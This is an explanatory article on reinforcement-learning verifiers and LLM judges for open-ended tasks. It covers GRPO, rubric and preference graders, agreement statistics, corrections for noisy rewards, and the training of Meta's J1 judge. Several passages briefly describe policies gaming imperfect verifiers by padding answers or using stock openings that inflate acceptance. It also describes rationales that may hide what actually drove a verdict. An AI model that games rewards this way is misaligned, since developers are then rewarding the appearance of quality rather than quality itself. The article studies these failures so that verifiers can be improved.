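# Reinforcement-learning verifiers for open-ended tasks: reliable judgements without a correct answer

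## What does a verifier check when a task has no correct answer?

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a verifier gives each one a reward (a number representing how good it was), and training makes the better-rewarded kind more likely. The verifier may be a few lines of code that compare a final answer with a stored one, or a second language model that reads and grades the response. Reinforcement learning has improved models fastest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay, giving advice or explaining a diagnosis, have many acceptable responses and no single correct answer to compare them with. Another model usually has to grade these responses, and its grades need some basis other than an answer key.

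### Policy, reward and GRPO

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to maximise the expected reward R(x, o), where o is the output the policy generates for a prompt x (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*). The reward can come from any source, including a rule, a person or another model.

A common way to turn rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates several responses to the same prompt. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses to an arithmetic problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages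 are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) is assigned its response's advantage, and the update makes the tokens of the two correct responses more probable and those of the two wrong ones less probable. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a reference version of itself. GRPO uses the group mean to estimate the expected reward, which takes less computation than training an extra network to do so, as older methods did.

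If all four responses earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences, so rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. This is harmless when a rule outputs only 1 or 0. But when a model grades four similar essays on a continuous scale, a gap of 0.01 may be pure noise, and GRPO will give it the same weight as a gap of 1.

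### Why mathematics and code came first

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a rule checks each answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name and a simple reward function that gives a fixed amount for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Its training set held about 30,000 prompts. Roughly half were mathematics problems, for which a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the stored one. The rest were instructions with a checkable constraint, and each constraint had its own small checking function. If the instruction were to write an essay of under 300 words, the function would check only the word count, so a dull or false essay could still receive the full reward.

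RLVR often uses GRPO with 1-or-0 rewards, as in the worked example. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes this version. Training this way requires many rewards. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each of 768 prompts before every round of updates, so each round had 6,144 responses to grade. String comparison or software tests can grade responses at that rate, unlike a panel of specialists.

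Mathematics benchmarks also have unusually short answers. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that reference answers averaged one word in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, and 1.3 words in that of MATH, a harder collection. The answers to their own school mathematics questions, taken from educational websites, averaged 34 to 54 words. Among real exam questions, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions drawn from many subjects had a single numerical answer that a rule can check.

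Outside that area, rules fail by rejecting correct answers in unfamiliar wording. Yu and colleagues had people mark responses to 50 mathematical and 50 general prompts as correct or incorrect, then measured how well different rewards separated the two groups. A score of 1 means that every correct response ranks above every incorrect one, and 0.5 is chance. The rule-based check scored 0.95 on the mathematical prompts and 0.61 on the general ones. The gap is wide, although 50 prompts of each kind is a small sample.

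Even where the rule works, it checks only the final answer, because, as Su and colleagues note, nobody has a reliable way to assess the individual steps. A response that reaches the right number through bad reasoning therefore gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

### Cheap to check, costly to check, and open-ended

Tasks fall into three groups: those with an answer that is easy to check, those with an answer that takes a lot of work to check, and those with no correct answer. Discussions of "unverifiable" tasks tend to conflate the last two.

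Some tasks have answers that are easy to check, such as arithmetic or writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

Responses to other tasks are right or wrong, but finding out which takes time and expertise. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, but a reader may need days to find the faulty line. A forty-page factual report contains hundreds of claims, each true or false. Su and colleagues observe that checking a response without a reference answer is as hard as finding the first mistake in it, and trained people get this wrong too. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong annotations at about 20% in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators labelled the steps of mathematical solutions. Better tools can make such a task easy to check. For example, a program can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics.

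Writing a short story or advising someone on whether to change careers has no single correct answer, and more time or expertise would not produce one. Two experienced editors can disagree about which of two stories is better without either being mistaken. In practice, a task is open-ended, rather than just hard to check, if unlimited checking effort would not settle such a disagreement.

Real requests mix factual claims with matters of choice. A medical explanation, for example, makes claims that a doctor could check, but it also involves choices of emphasis, length and tone that no check would settle. A verifier for such a task has to judge both, and judging one well is no evidence that it judges the other well. Existing classifications often don't separate the two. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts training data by the kind of check available,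 and its category of "judgment-required verification" includes factuality datasets alongside medical, safety and rubric data. This grouping is reasonable as a guide to engineering, since no deterministic program can check any of these. But a judge can be wrong about a factual claim, whereas career advice may have no correct answer to get wrong, only a standard that someone has to choose.

### Three kinds of grader

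The oldest of the three graders in wide use is the preference-based reward model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes the usual construction. Engineers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number, then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has chosen one of each pair. The training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that each choice is a noisy reflection of it. If the two responses have scores a and b, then

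P(first preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two responses score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first response and 1.31 if they picked the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

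Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. The scale therefore has no zero and no pass mark. A reward model can assign a high probability that one bad answer is better than another, and the scores won't show that both are bad. This isn't a problem for GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant that all the scores share, but it is a limitation for anyone who wants to know whether a response is good enough to use, or why it scored as it did.

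A rubric-based grader scores a response against a list of weighted criteria, which a person or a model writes, usually for one prompt. An LLM judge (a language model that grades responses) marks the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into a reward. For a question about sudden chest pain, one criterion might be that the response tells the reader to call an ambulance, and another that it does not present a guess as a diagnosis. Each mark is a narrower claim than "this is a good answer", and a second reader can dispute it separately. Whoever wrote the rubric decided that these criteria, with these weights, amount to quality, and the rubric itself cannot justify that decision. Li and colleagues warn that if developers keep the rubric or the identity of the judge hidden, an apparent improvement may only be a fit to one judge's preferences.

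An RL-trained verifier is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing about a response before giving a verdict or a score. The verifier is therefore itself a policy, and its judgements need their own reward. In the simplest arrangement, it compares two essays and receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches a label and 0 otherwise. If two of four sampled judgements of the same pair match the label, the rewards and advantages are the same as in the arithmetic problem. A reader can inspect the written reasons, or rationale, but they may not be the actual basis of the verdict. Li and colleagues point to research in which models' rationales left out the factors that drove the answer.

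These designs can overlap. An RL-trained verifier can grade with a rubric, and it often learns from the same preference pairs that would train a Bradley-Terry model. The designs differ partly in what information the grader uses and partly in how it learned to grade.

### Methods that keep the reference answer

Several projects have extended RLVR beyond mathematics and code, but the way they compute the reward excludes open-ended tasks. This is true even of the two that have "without verifiers" in their titles.

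VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, assumes that exactly one answer string is correct. In ordinary RLVR, the policy reasons, samples an answer, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right. Averaged over many samples, the reward for a given piece of reasoning equals the probability that the policy goes on to give the right answer. VeriFree calculates that probability directly by replacing the policy's own answer with the reference answer and computing the probability the policy assigns to it after that reasoning. If the reasoning leads to the reference answer 30% of the time, VeriFree always gives a reward of 0.3, while ordinary RLVR gives a reward of 1 for an average of three samples in ten. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's varies less. On MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with VeriFree scored 67.2%, compared with 65.9%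 for one trained with a separate verifier model. The two methods performed equally well for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The probability of a long answer is an unreliable reward because one unlikely token can make the whole product small, and VeriFree's training data kept only answers of fewer than seven tokens. RLPR, from Yu and colleagues, averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In their example, the products of the sets (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) differ fivefold, but the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. Without averaging, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. RLPR also subtracts the probability that the reference answer would have had with no reasoning before it, and this rewards the policy only for what its reasoning added. Finally, it drops prompts whose rewards barely vary, which removes some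 of the cases in which GRPO would amplify noise.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* simplifies the verifier's task to comparing a response with an expert's reference answer. A model reads the question, the reference answer and the last step of the policy's response, and outputs 1 if the last step matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The probability of that output can serve as a graded reward. Su and colleagues compared the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, with those of GPT-4o and found close agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) above 0.86 on mathematics and above 0.88 on college-level questions. The college-level questions were originally multiple-choice items, from which Su and colleagues removed the wrong options. The result shows that matching is a well-defined task for these models, but not whether they would agree about an essay.

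All three methods help with answers that are hard to check. An expert does the hard work once, by writing the reference, and every later comparison takes little effort. For an open-ended task, one reference is not enough. If many answers are acceptable, the expected reward for a piece of reasoning is the total probability of all of them, and the reference contributes one term to that sum. When the answer is 8/5, the other terms are alternative spellings such as 1.6, and Zhou and colleagues found that adding equivalent answers to the training data helped only slightly. When the task is a letter of condolence, there are too many acceptable letters to count, and nobody has a rule for deciding which letters are acceptable. One reference letter would account for almost none of the total, and the policy would earn reward for reasoning that made that letter's exact wording more predictable. A matching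 model does no better, since two excellent letters may have hardly a sentence in common.

### Where the verifier's own labels come from

A verifier for an open-ended task has to judge without a reference answer, and training it, or even deciding that it judges well, requires labels. These can come from people choosing between responses or from a stronger model, which is cheaper and now common. *Tulu 3* compared several models as judges for its preference data, found that the leading ones produced similar results, and settled on GPT-4o partly for its price and speed. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, because even with reference answers they had no ground truth for whether a given response matched. Another option is to train the verifier on tasks that do have answers, though whether the skill carries over to tasks without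 them is an empirical question.

The labels limit what a verifier's verdict can mean. The 20% error figure for PRM800K is meaningful because each step in that dataset is either valid or invalid, so a more careful reader can find the mistakes. No equivalent figure exists for a thousand choices between short stories. Researchers can measure how often annotators disagree with each other and how often the verifier disagrees with them, but neither is an error rate unless somebody first decides whose judgement counts as correct.

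A verifier may still judge better than the people who labelled its data. The Bradley-Terry model treats individual choices as noisy, and with enough pairs the annotators' random errors should largely cancel, but the biases they share will not. If most of them favour longer answers, more data only teaches the verifier that preference more precisely, and a policy trained against it can earn reward by padding its answers. A verifier trained on the annotators' choices predicts what similar people would choose, and one trained on a larger model's verdicts predicts that model's verdicts. Showing that either prediction tracks the quality a reader wants requires evidence from outside the training labels.

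## How can a verifier's accuracy be measured without an answer key?

Without an answer key, developers can only check a verifier against other judgements. They can compare its verdicts with those of people or stronger models grading the same responses. They can also check whether it agrees with itself when they run it twice on the same input or swap the order of two responses. These self-checks are easy to run, but they only detect instability, so they miss errors that the verifier makes consistently.

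### Consistency is not accuracy

A verifier can be 100% consistent and still be wrong. Suppose it always picks the longer of two responses, and someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. They are not. One reply explains this in two sentences and recommends calling a pharmacist, while the other argues for six paragraphs that the combination is harmless. The verifier picks the second reply on every run, regardless of the order in which the replies appear, and it makes the same mistake on every pair in which the better response is shorter.

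A verifier that always picks the first response would give the same answer each time a comparison was repeated, but would choose the other response if their order were swapped. The swap test therefore catches position bias, which repetition misses, but neither test catches a preference for length. Developers can also make a judge almost perfectly repeatable by always taking its most probable output, but this does not improve its accuracy.

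Current judges are very repeatable but somewhat less robust to swapping the order of the two responses. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median 2026 LLM judge kept its verdict in 96–99% of repeated runs and 93% of swaps. Small models do worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar, a set of response pairs with human preference labels, compared with 12–15% for much stronger MiniMax models. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by counting a pairwise verdict as correct only if it is correct in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

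### Measuring agreement with people

The share of verdicts that match is a misleading measure of agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, includes physicians' marks on whether a response met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed all 60,896 of these marks and found that 77% were "met". A grader that marked every criterion as met without reading anything would therefore agree with the physicians 77% of the time.

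Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders assigned verdicts at random, each at their usual rates. For the grader that never reads, both are 0.77, so kappa is 0.

Medical benchmarks more often use macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of times the grader gave that verdict correctly, FP the number of times it gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives this as its reason for using macro-F1. The grader that always answers "met" without reading scores 0.87 on "met" and 0 on "not met", so its macro-F1 is about 0.44.

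*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that correcting for chance lowered every judge's agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points.

### How closely do people agree with each other?

HealthBench's physicians disagreed about 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. Two physicians who each marked a random 77% of criteria as met would agree 65% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36. HealthBench reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, depending on the type of criterion, and the same range between physicians and its model grader, GPT-4.1. The grader's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

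Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in the physicians' leniency explained 2.4% of the variation in marks, so removing unusually harsh graders would barely reduce it. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but these flaws accounted for only about 3% of the variation, so clearer prompts should raise agreement only a little.

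Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses but disagreed about borderline ones. This is partly an artefact, because quality and agreement were measured from the same marks, but a smaller effect remained after correcting for that. The disagreement is also a concern for training, because GRPO often compares responses of similar quality, so many of the comparisons a verifier makes may be the kind that people find hardest.

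People sometimes agree more closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. Developers need to measure human agreement for each task, because 75% agreement with people would be a good result for a verifier in HealthBench but a poor one in this study.

A verifier can agree with people more than they agree with each other, so human agreement is not strictly a ceiling on what a verifier can achieve, though it is often described as one. Suppose a yes-or-no criterion has a true answer and each physician independently gets it right 85% of the time. Two physicians will agree in 74.5% of cases (both right in 72.25%, both wrong in 2.25%), while a perfect verifier would agree with each of them 85% of the time. But a verifier could also exceed human agreement by predicting the mistakes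 or tastes that most people share, and we can't tell from agreement figures which it is doing.

Developers usually settle for showing that a grader is about as good as another human grader. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently mark 159 responses. Each physician is then scored against the other two, and a fourth decides wherever those two disagree. The automated grader passes if its macro-F1 is at or above the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. Oddly, a smaller sample makes the second condition easier to meet, because it widens the interval.

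### Agreement with stronger models

Expert marks are expensive, so developers often use a reference panel of stronger models instead. Choosing models from different companies makes it less likely that they all share the same quirk. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific prompts, and candidate verifiers marked each answer against a rubric. The table compares the marks of five candidates with the panel's majority vote.

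| Verifier | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | Wrongly accepted: medicine | Wrongly accepted: science | Wrongly rejected: medicine | Wrongly rejected: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
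| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The error columns are shares of all judgements, so the three figures for each field add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The share of unmet criteria that a verifier accepts is higher than the columns show. For instance, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly accepted criteria in 37.1% of all medical judgements. If the panel rejected 60% of the medical criteria, the model accepted 62% of those it should have rejected.

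Nearly all of the weakest verifier's mistakes are incorrect responses that it accepts. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found the same tendency in most model-based verifiers. One exception was a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2% of incorrect responses but rejected 39% of correct ones.

Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of marks. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the members with medical and science experts on a separate set of roughly 3,200 marks per field, and the members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 macro-F1 out of 100. The two measures are on different scales, but the panel members seem to agree with one another more than with the experts.

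GPT-OSS-120B, one of the verifiers the panel was meant to check, scored 80.2 and 80.1 against the same experts, so the expert marks are no evidence that the panel is the better judge. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, which is 4 to 6 points behind GPT-OSS-120B. Measured against the panel, the gap was 9 to 16 points. The gaps may differ because the experts' marks are noisier, or because the strong models share habits that the panel rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference and not ground truth, which seems right.

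Other studies have found that judge models share habits. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, judge models from three companies agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did. The models matched the annotators' labels 96–98% of the time on whether a response contained a given element. On quality, the best of the three had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human scores.

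Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because their mistakes overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Repeated votes from a single model add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 48.2%.

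### What judge benchmarks measure

Researchers also compare judges on shared benchmarks, but many of the questions in them have correct answers. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect responses to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so its labels come from answer keys and software tests. RM-Bench pairs a good response with a subtly wrong one and varies their length and formatting to test whether style sways the judge. RewardBench collects pairs of better and worse responses from existing datasets on chat, safety and reasoning. Some of its labels reflect human preferences and others reflect known errors. One part of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and another uses questions with known answers.

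A high score on JudgeBench is good evidence that a judge can recognise a correct solution, but weak evidence that it can choose the better of two essays. Results transfer poorly even between existing benchmarks. In *Reliability without Validity*, some of the 21 judges moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks.

### How errors weaken the reward

Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction f of bad responses (its false-positive rate) and rejects a fraction m of good ones (its false-negative rate). Accepted responses earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0. A response that is good with probability p then has an expected reward of

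p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − m)p

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, responses that are good 50% of the time earn 0.45 on average, and those that are good 70% of the time earn 0.59. A 0.20 gap in quality therefore produces a 0.14 gap in reward. If f + m = 1, every response has the same expected reward, so the policy can't learn which responses are better, and if f + m is greater than 1, worse responses earn more on average.

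The factor 1 − f − m, which statisticians call Youden's J, measures how much of the signal remains. If the panel rejected 60% of the medical criteria and was always right, J would be about 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.36 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

GRPO's normalisation does not undo the effect of verifier errors. In a large group where half the responses are good, a perfect verifier gives good and bad responses advantages of +1 and −1. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the average advantages shrink to about +0.7 and −0.7, and individual responses often get an advantage with the wrong sign. Measuring the same difference equally well would take roughly twice as many graded responses.

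Experiments on tasks with known answers broadly support the formula, but J alone doesn't determine the outcome. In a run described by Gupta and Joshi, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although J was just 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In a study of code generation with J fixed at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives.

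### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know f and m, they can undo the average distortion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. One, the backward correction, replaces each observed reward r with (r − f) / J, where J = 1 − f − m. In the running example, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. A good response is accepted 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 1, and a bad response's averages 0, as with a perfect verifier. But when J is small, dividing by it makes individual rewards very noisy.

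The forward correction needs only m. It weights the update for an accepted response by m and for a rejected one by m − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 here. Good responses then get an average weight of 0 and bad ones −0.7, so the average update points in the right direction, away from bad responses. Neither correction works if developers feed the new values into standard GRPO, because its normalisation cancels the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation.

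They tested both methods on mathematics, where they could compare the verdicts with the truth. With artificial errors at the rates used above, corrected training performed almost as well as training with perfect rewards. For natural errors, they estimated m by having a second model recheck a sample of the answers that a rule had rejected. Using this estimate in the forward correction raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks from 41.1% to 43.1%. Training directly on an LLM judge's verdicts gave an average of 29.6%.

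Correcting every reward by the verifier's average error rates assumes that, among equally correct responses, its errors don't depend on what the responses contain. LLM judges violate this assumption. Gupta and Joshi report that meaningless symbols or stock openings such as "let's solve this step by step" raised the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B, a large model, to 67%. The correction would leave responses with these openings with too much reward, and the policy could learn to use them. Such corrections still helped when Cai and colleagues made false negatives depend on the answer's format, but they chose those errors in advance rather than letting a policy find new ones.

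On an open-ended task, f and m also depend on whose judgement counts as correct. If developers estimate them against the judgements of physicians or a panel, the corrected reward approximates that group's opinion.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

The same formula applies to evaluation, which estimates how often a model's responses are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human-labelled responses to estimate the judge's error rates and correct the average. The correction requires many more labels when the judge is close to chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that a low J could also make such corrections unstable.

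A judge with high agreement still needs a correction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 92% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 8 points. It might overstate one model's score and understate another's, so in the worst case it can only rank two models reliably if they are more than 16 points apart.

They then derive a limit on how much a judge can help, even after the best possible correction. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 responses, and people who check 200 of them find that it is too generous by 6 points. The corrected estimate is 64%, and its precision depends mainly on how noisy the 6-point figure is. With unlimited judge verdicts and an optimal weighting, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones.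 Their main theorem is that this reduction can't exceed half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

A small example shows how the limit arises. A model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gives 10 wrong verdicts on those 100 answers. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 bad answers and also 10 good ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. If it instead accepts 5 bad answers and rejects 5 good ones, its agreement is still 90%, but the saving falls to 20%. As the model's accuracy rises towards 100%, with the judge no more accurate than the model, the best-case saving approaches but never exceeds 50%. In experiments on exam questions and chat responses, Dorner and colleagues found larger savings only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

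The theorem does not cover every verifier, because a model can be better at judging answers than at writing them. But a judge has to be very accurate to save more than half of the labels. If half of all responses are good and the judge is equally likely to misjudge good and bad ones, it needs more than about 85% agreement with the truth. At 75%, the top of the range for HealthBench's physicians, it would save only a quarter of the labels.

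## How is a verifier trained by reinforcement learning?

A verifier trained by RL is usually rewarded for picking the better of two responses whose ranking the developers already know. A simple rule can check its choice even if no rule could check the responses themselves. The hard part is then getting the ranked pairs, and their source largely determines what the verifier learns.

J1, a family of LLM judges from Meta, is a well-documented example. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it entirely on synthetic pairs of responses, so nobody had to pick the better response in each pair by hand.

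### Pairs with a known ranking

J1's training set contains 22,000 pairs of responses. For 5,000 of them, the prompt is a problem from the MATH collection, and the worse response is one that doesn't match the stored answer. The other 17,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. These prompts have no stored answers, so the worse response has to be created deliberately. A language model writes a distorted version of the user's instruction and answers it, and that answer is used as the worse response to the original instruction.

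Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a week of winter camping, and the distorted instruction asks for one for a week at a beach resort. The resort list may be clear and complete, but it doesn't meet the user's request, so the label marking it as worse is correct even though no one compared the two lists. The method is less reliable when the distortion is slight, because the answer to the distorted instruction may be just as good for the user, or better.

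An earlier Meta judge, EvalPlanner, learned from the same pairs through direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of better and worse outputs instead of rewarding new ones as the model produces them. J1 beat EvalPlanner overall on the PPE benchmark by 1.7 points at 70 billion parameters and 5.7 points at 8 billion. This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning helped, since both judges learned from the same data.

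### Rewarding the verdict

J1 starts from Llama models that already follow instructions. The prompt tells the model to set out its criteria, compare the two responses in detail, write a reference answer where that helps, and then name the better response. GRPO samples five judgements for each prompt. A judgement receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

The reward doesn't score the reasoning, but GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an output, so reasoning that tends to end in a correct verdict becomes more likely. Whitehouse and colleagues observed the trained judges outlining criteria, writing reference answers and rechecking whether responses were correct. The prompt includes instructions for the first two, so only the rechecking could be something the model learned to do without being told.

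The correctness reward does little by itself to discourage position bias. A judge that always picks the first response is right about half the time, so its average reward is about 0.5, the same as if it picked at random. J1's training batches therefore include every pair in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the verdict is right in both orders. With this reward, a judge that always picks the first response gets 0, while one that picks at random averages 0.25.

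Suppose the judge tends to favour whichever of the two packing lists it reads first. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use four judgements in each order instead of five, and pair each judgement in one order with one from the other.

| Order | Correctness rewards | Advantages | Consistency rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping list first | 1, 1, 1, 1 | none | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
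| Resort list first | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

Under the correctness reward, the model learns nothing from the easier order. Under the consistency reward, two correct judgements in that order get a negative advantage because the judgements paired with them were wrong. This penalises verdicts that were right only because of position, but also some sound reasoning whose paired judgement happened to be wrong.

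If the judge is right with probability p in one order and q in the other, and the two judgements are independent, the expected consistency reward is pq. In the example, p = 1 and q = 0.5, so a small improvement in the weak order raises the expected reward twice as much as the same improvement in the strong one, whereas both would raise the expected correctness reward equally.

In experiments with the 8-billion-parameter model, the consistency reward made the judge steadier but no better at telling good responses from bad. On the half of PPE that has known answers, the share of verdicts that changed when the responses swapped places fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. But accuracy in a single order slipped from 59.2% to 58.4%. J1's main results come from models trained on both orders without the consistency reward, and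 the 70-billion-parameter version still changed its verdict on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried giving wrong verdicts a reward of −1 instead of 0, and reported that this made results marginally worse. JudgeBench accuracy rose by 2.9 points, RM-Bench fell by 2.6, and FollowBenchEval, which tests whether a judge detects broken constraints, fell by 6.3. But the two schemes are equivalent under standard GRPO, because rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, −1, −1, 1 both become advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. If J1 used the standard formula and every output got one of the two values, these differences are variation between training runs, which Whitehouse and colleagues don't discuss. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs here and FollowBenchEval 205, so it makes sense to distrust gains of a few points on either.

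### Scoring one response at a time

GRPO needs a reward for every response in a group, so using it with a judge that compares pairs takes many judgements. With eight responses to a prompt, scoring each one alone takes eight judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a pointwise judge without any labelled scores. They split each pair of responses and have the model score each one from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. If the better response gets the higher score, both judgements receive a reward of 1. Otherwise, both receive 0. Scores of 7.5 and 6 earn the same reward as 3 and 1, so the scale has no pass mark, as with a Bradley-Terry model. If the better response gets a reasonable 6 and the worse one an inflated 8, both judgements receive 0, even though only the second score was at fault.

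A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect it, but it can give both the same score. The 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge gave tied scores on 9.4% of PPE's pairs with known answers and ranked 53.8% of all the pairs correctly. The pairwise judge was right in both orders on 39.1%. Whitehouse and colleagues take this as an advantage for the pointwise judge, but the pairwise judge had to be right twice. It ranked 59.2% correctly when only one order was counted.

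The 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge agreed with 50.6% of the human preferences in PPE, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise version. Averaging 32 scores per response raised the pointwise judge's agreement to 65.1%. Much of the shortfall was probably due to ties, which count as errors and which averaging breaks. But averaging gives up the pointwise judge's savings in compute, since scoring eight responses 32 times each takes 256 judgements.

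### J1's results on checkable and open-ended pairs

The table compares J1 with the Llama models it started from. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval count a verdict only if it is right in both orders of the two responses.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | J1-70B | Change at 70B | Change at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 65.9 | 66.3 | +0.4 | +3.9 |
| PPE, known answers | 65.7 | 72.9 | +7.2 | +4.5 |
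| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 60.0 | +11.4 | +9.7 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 82.7 | +13.2 | +19.4 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.3 | +7.9 | +16.2 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 69.3 | +17.1 | +18.1 |

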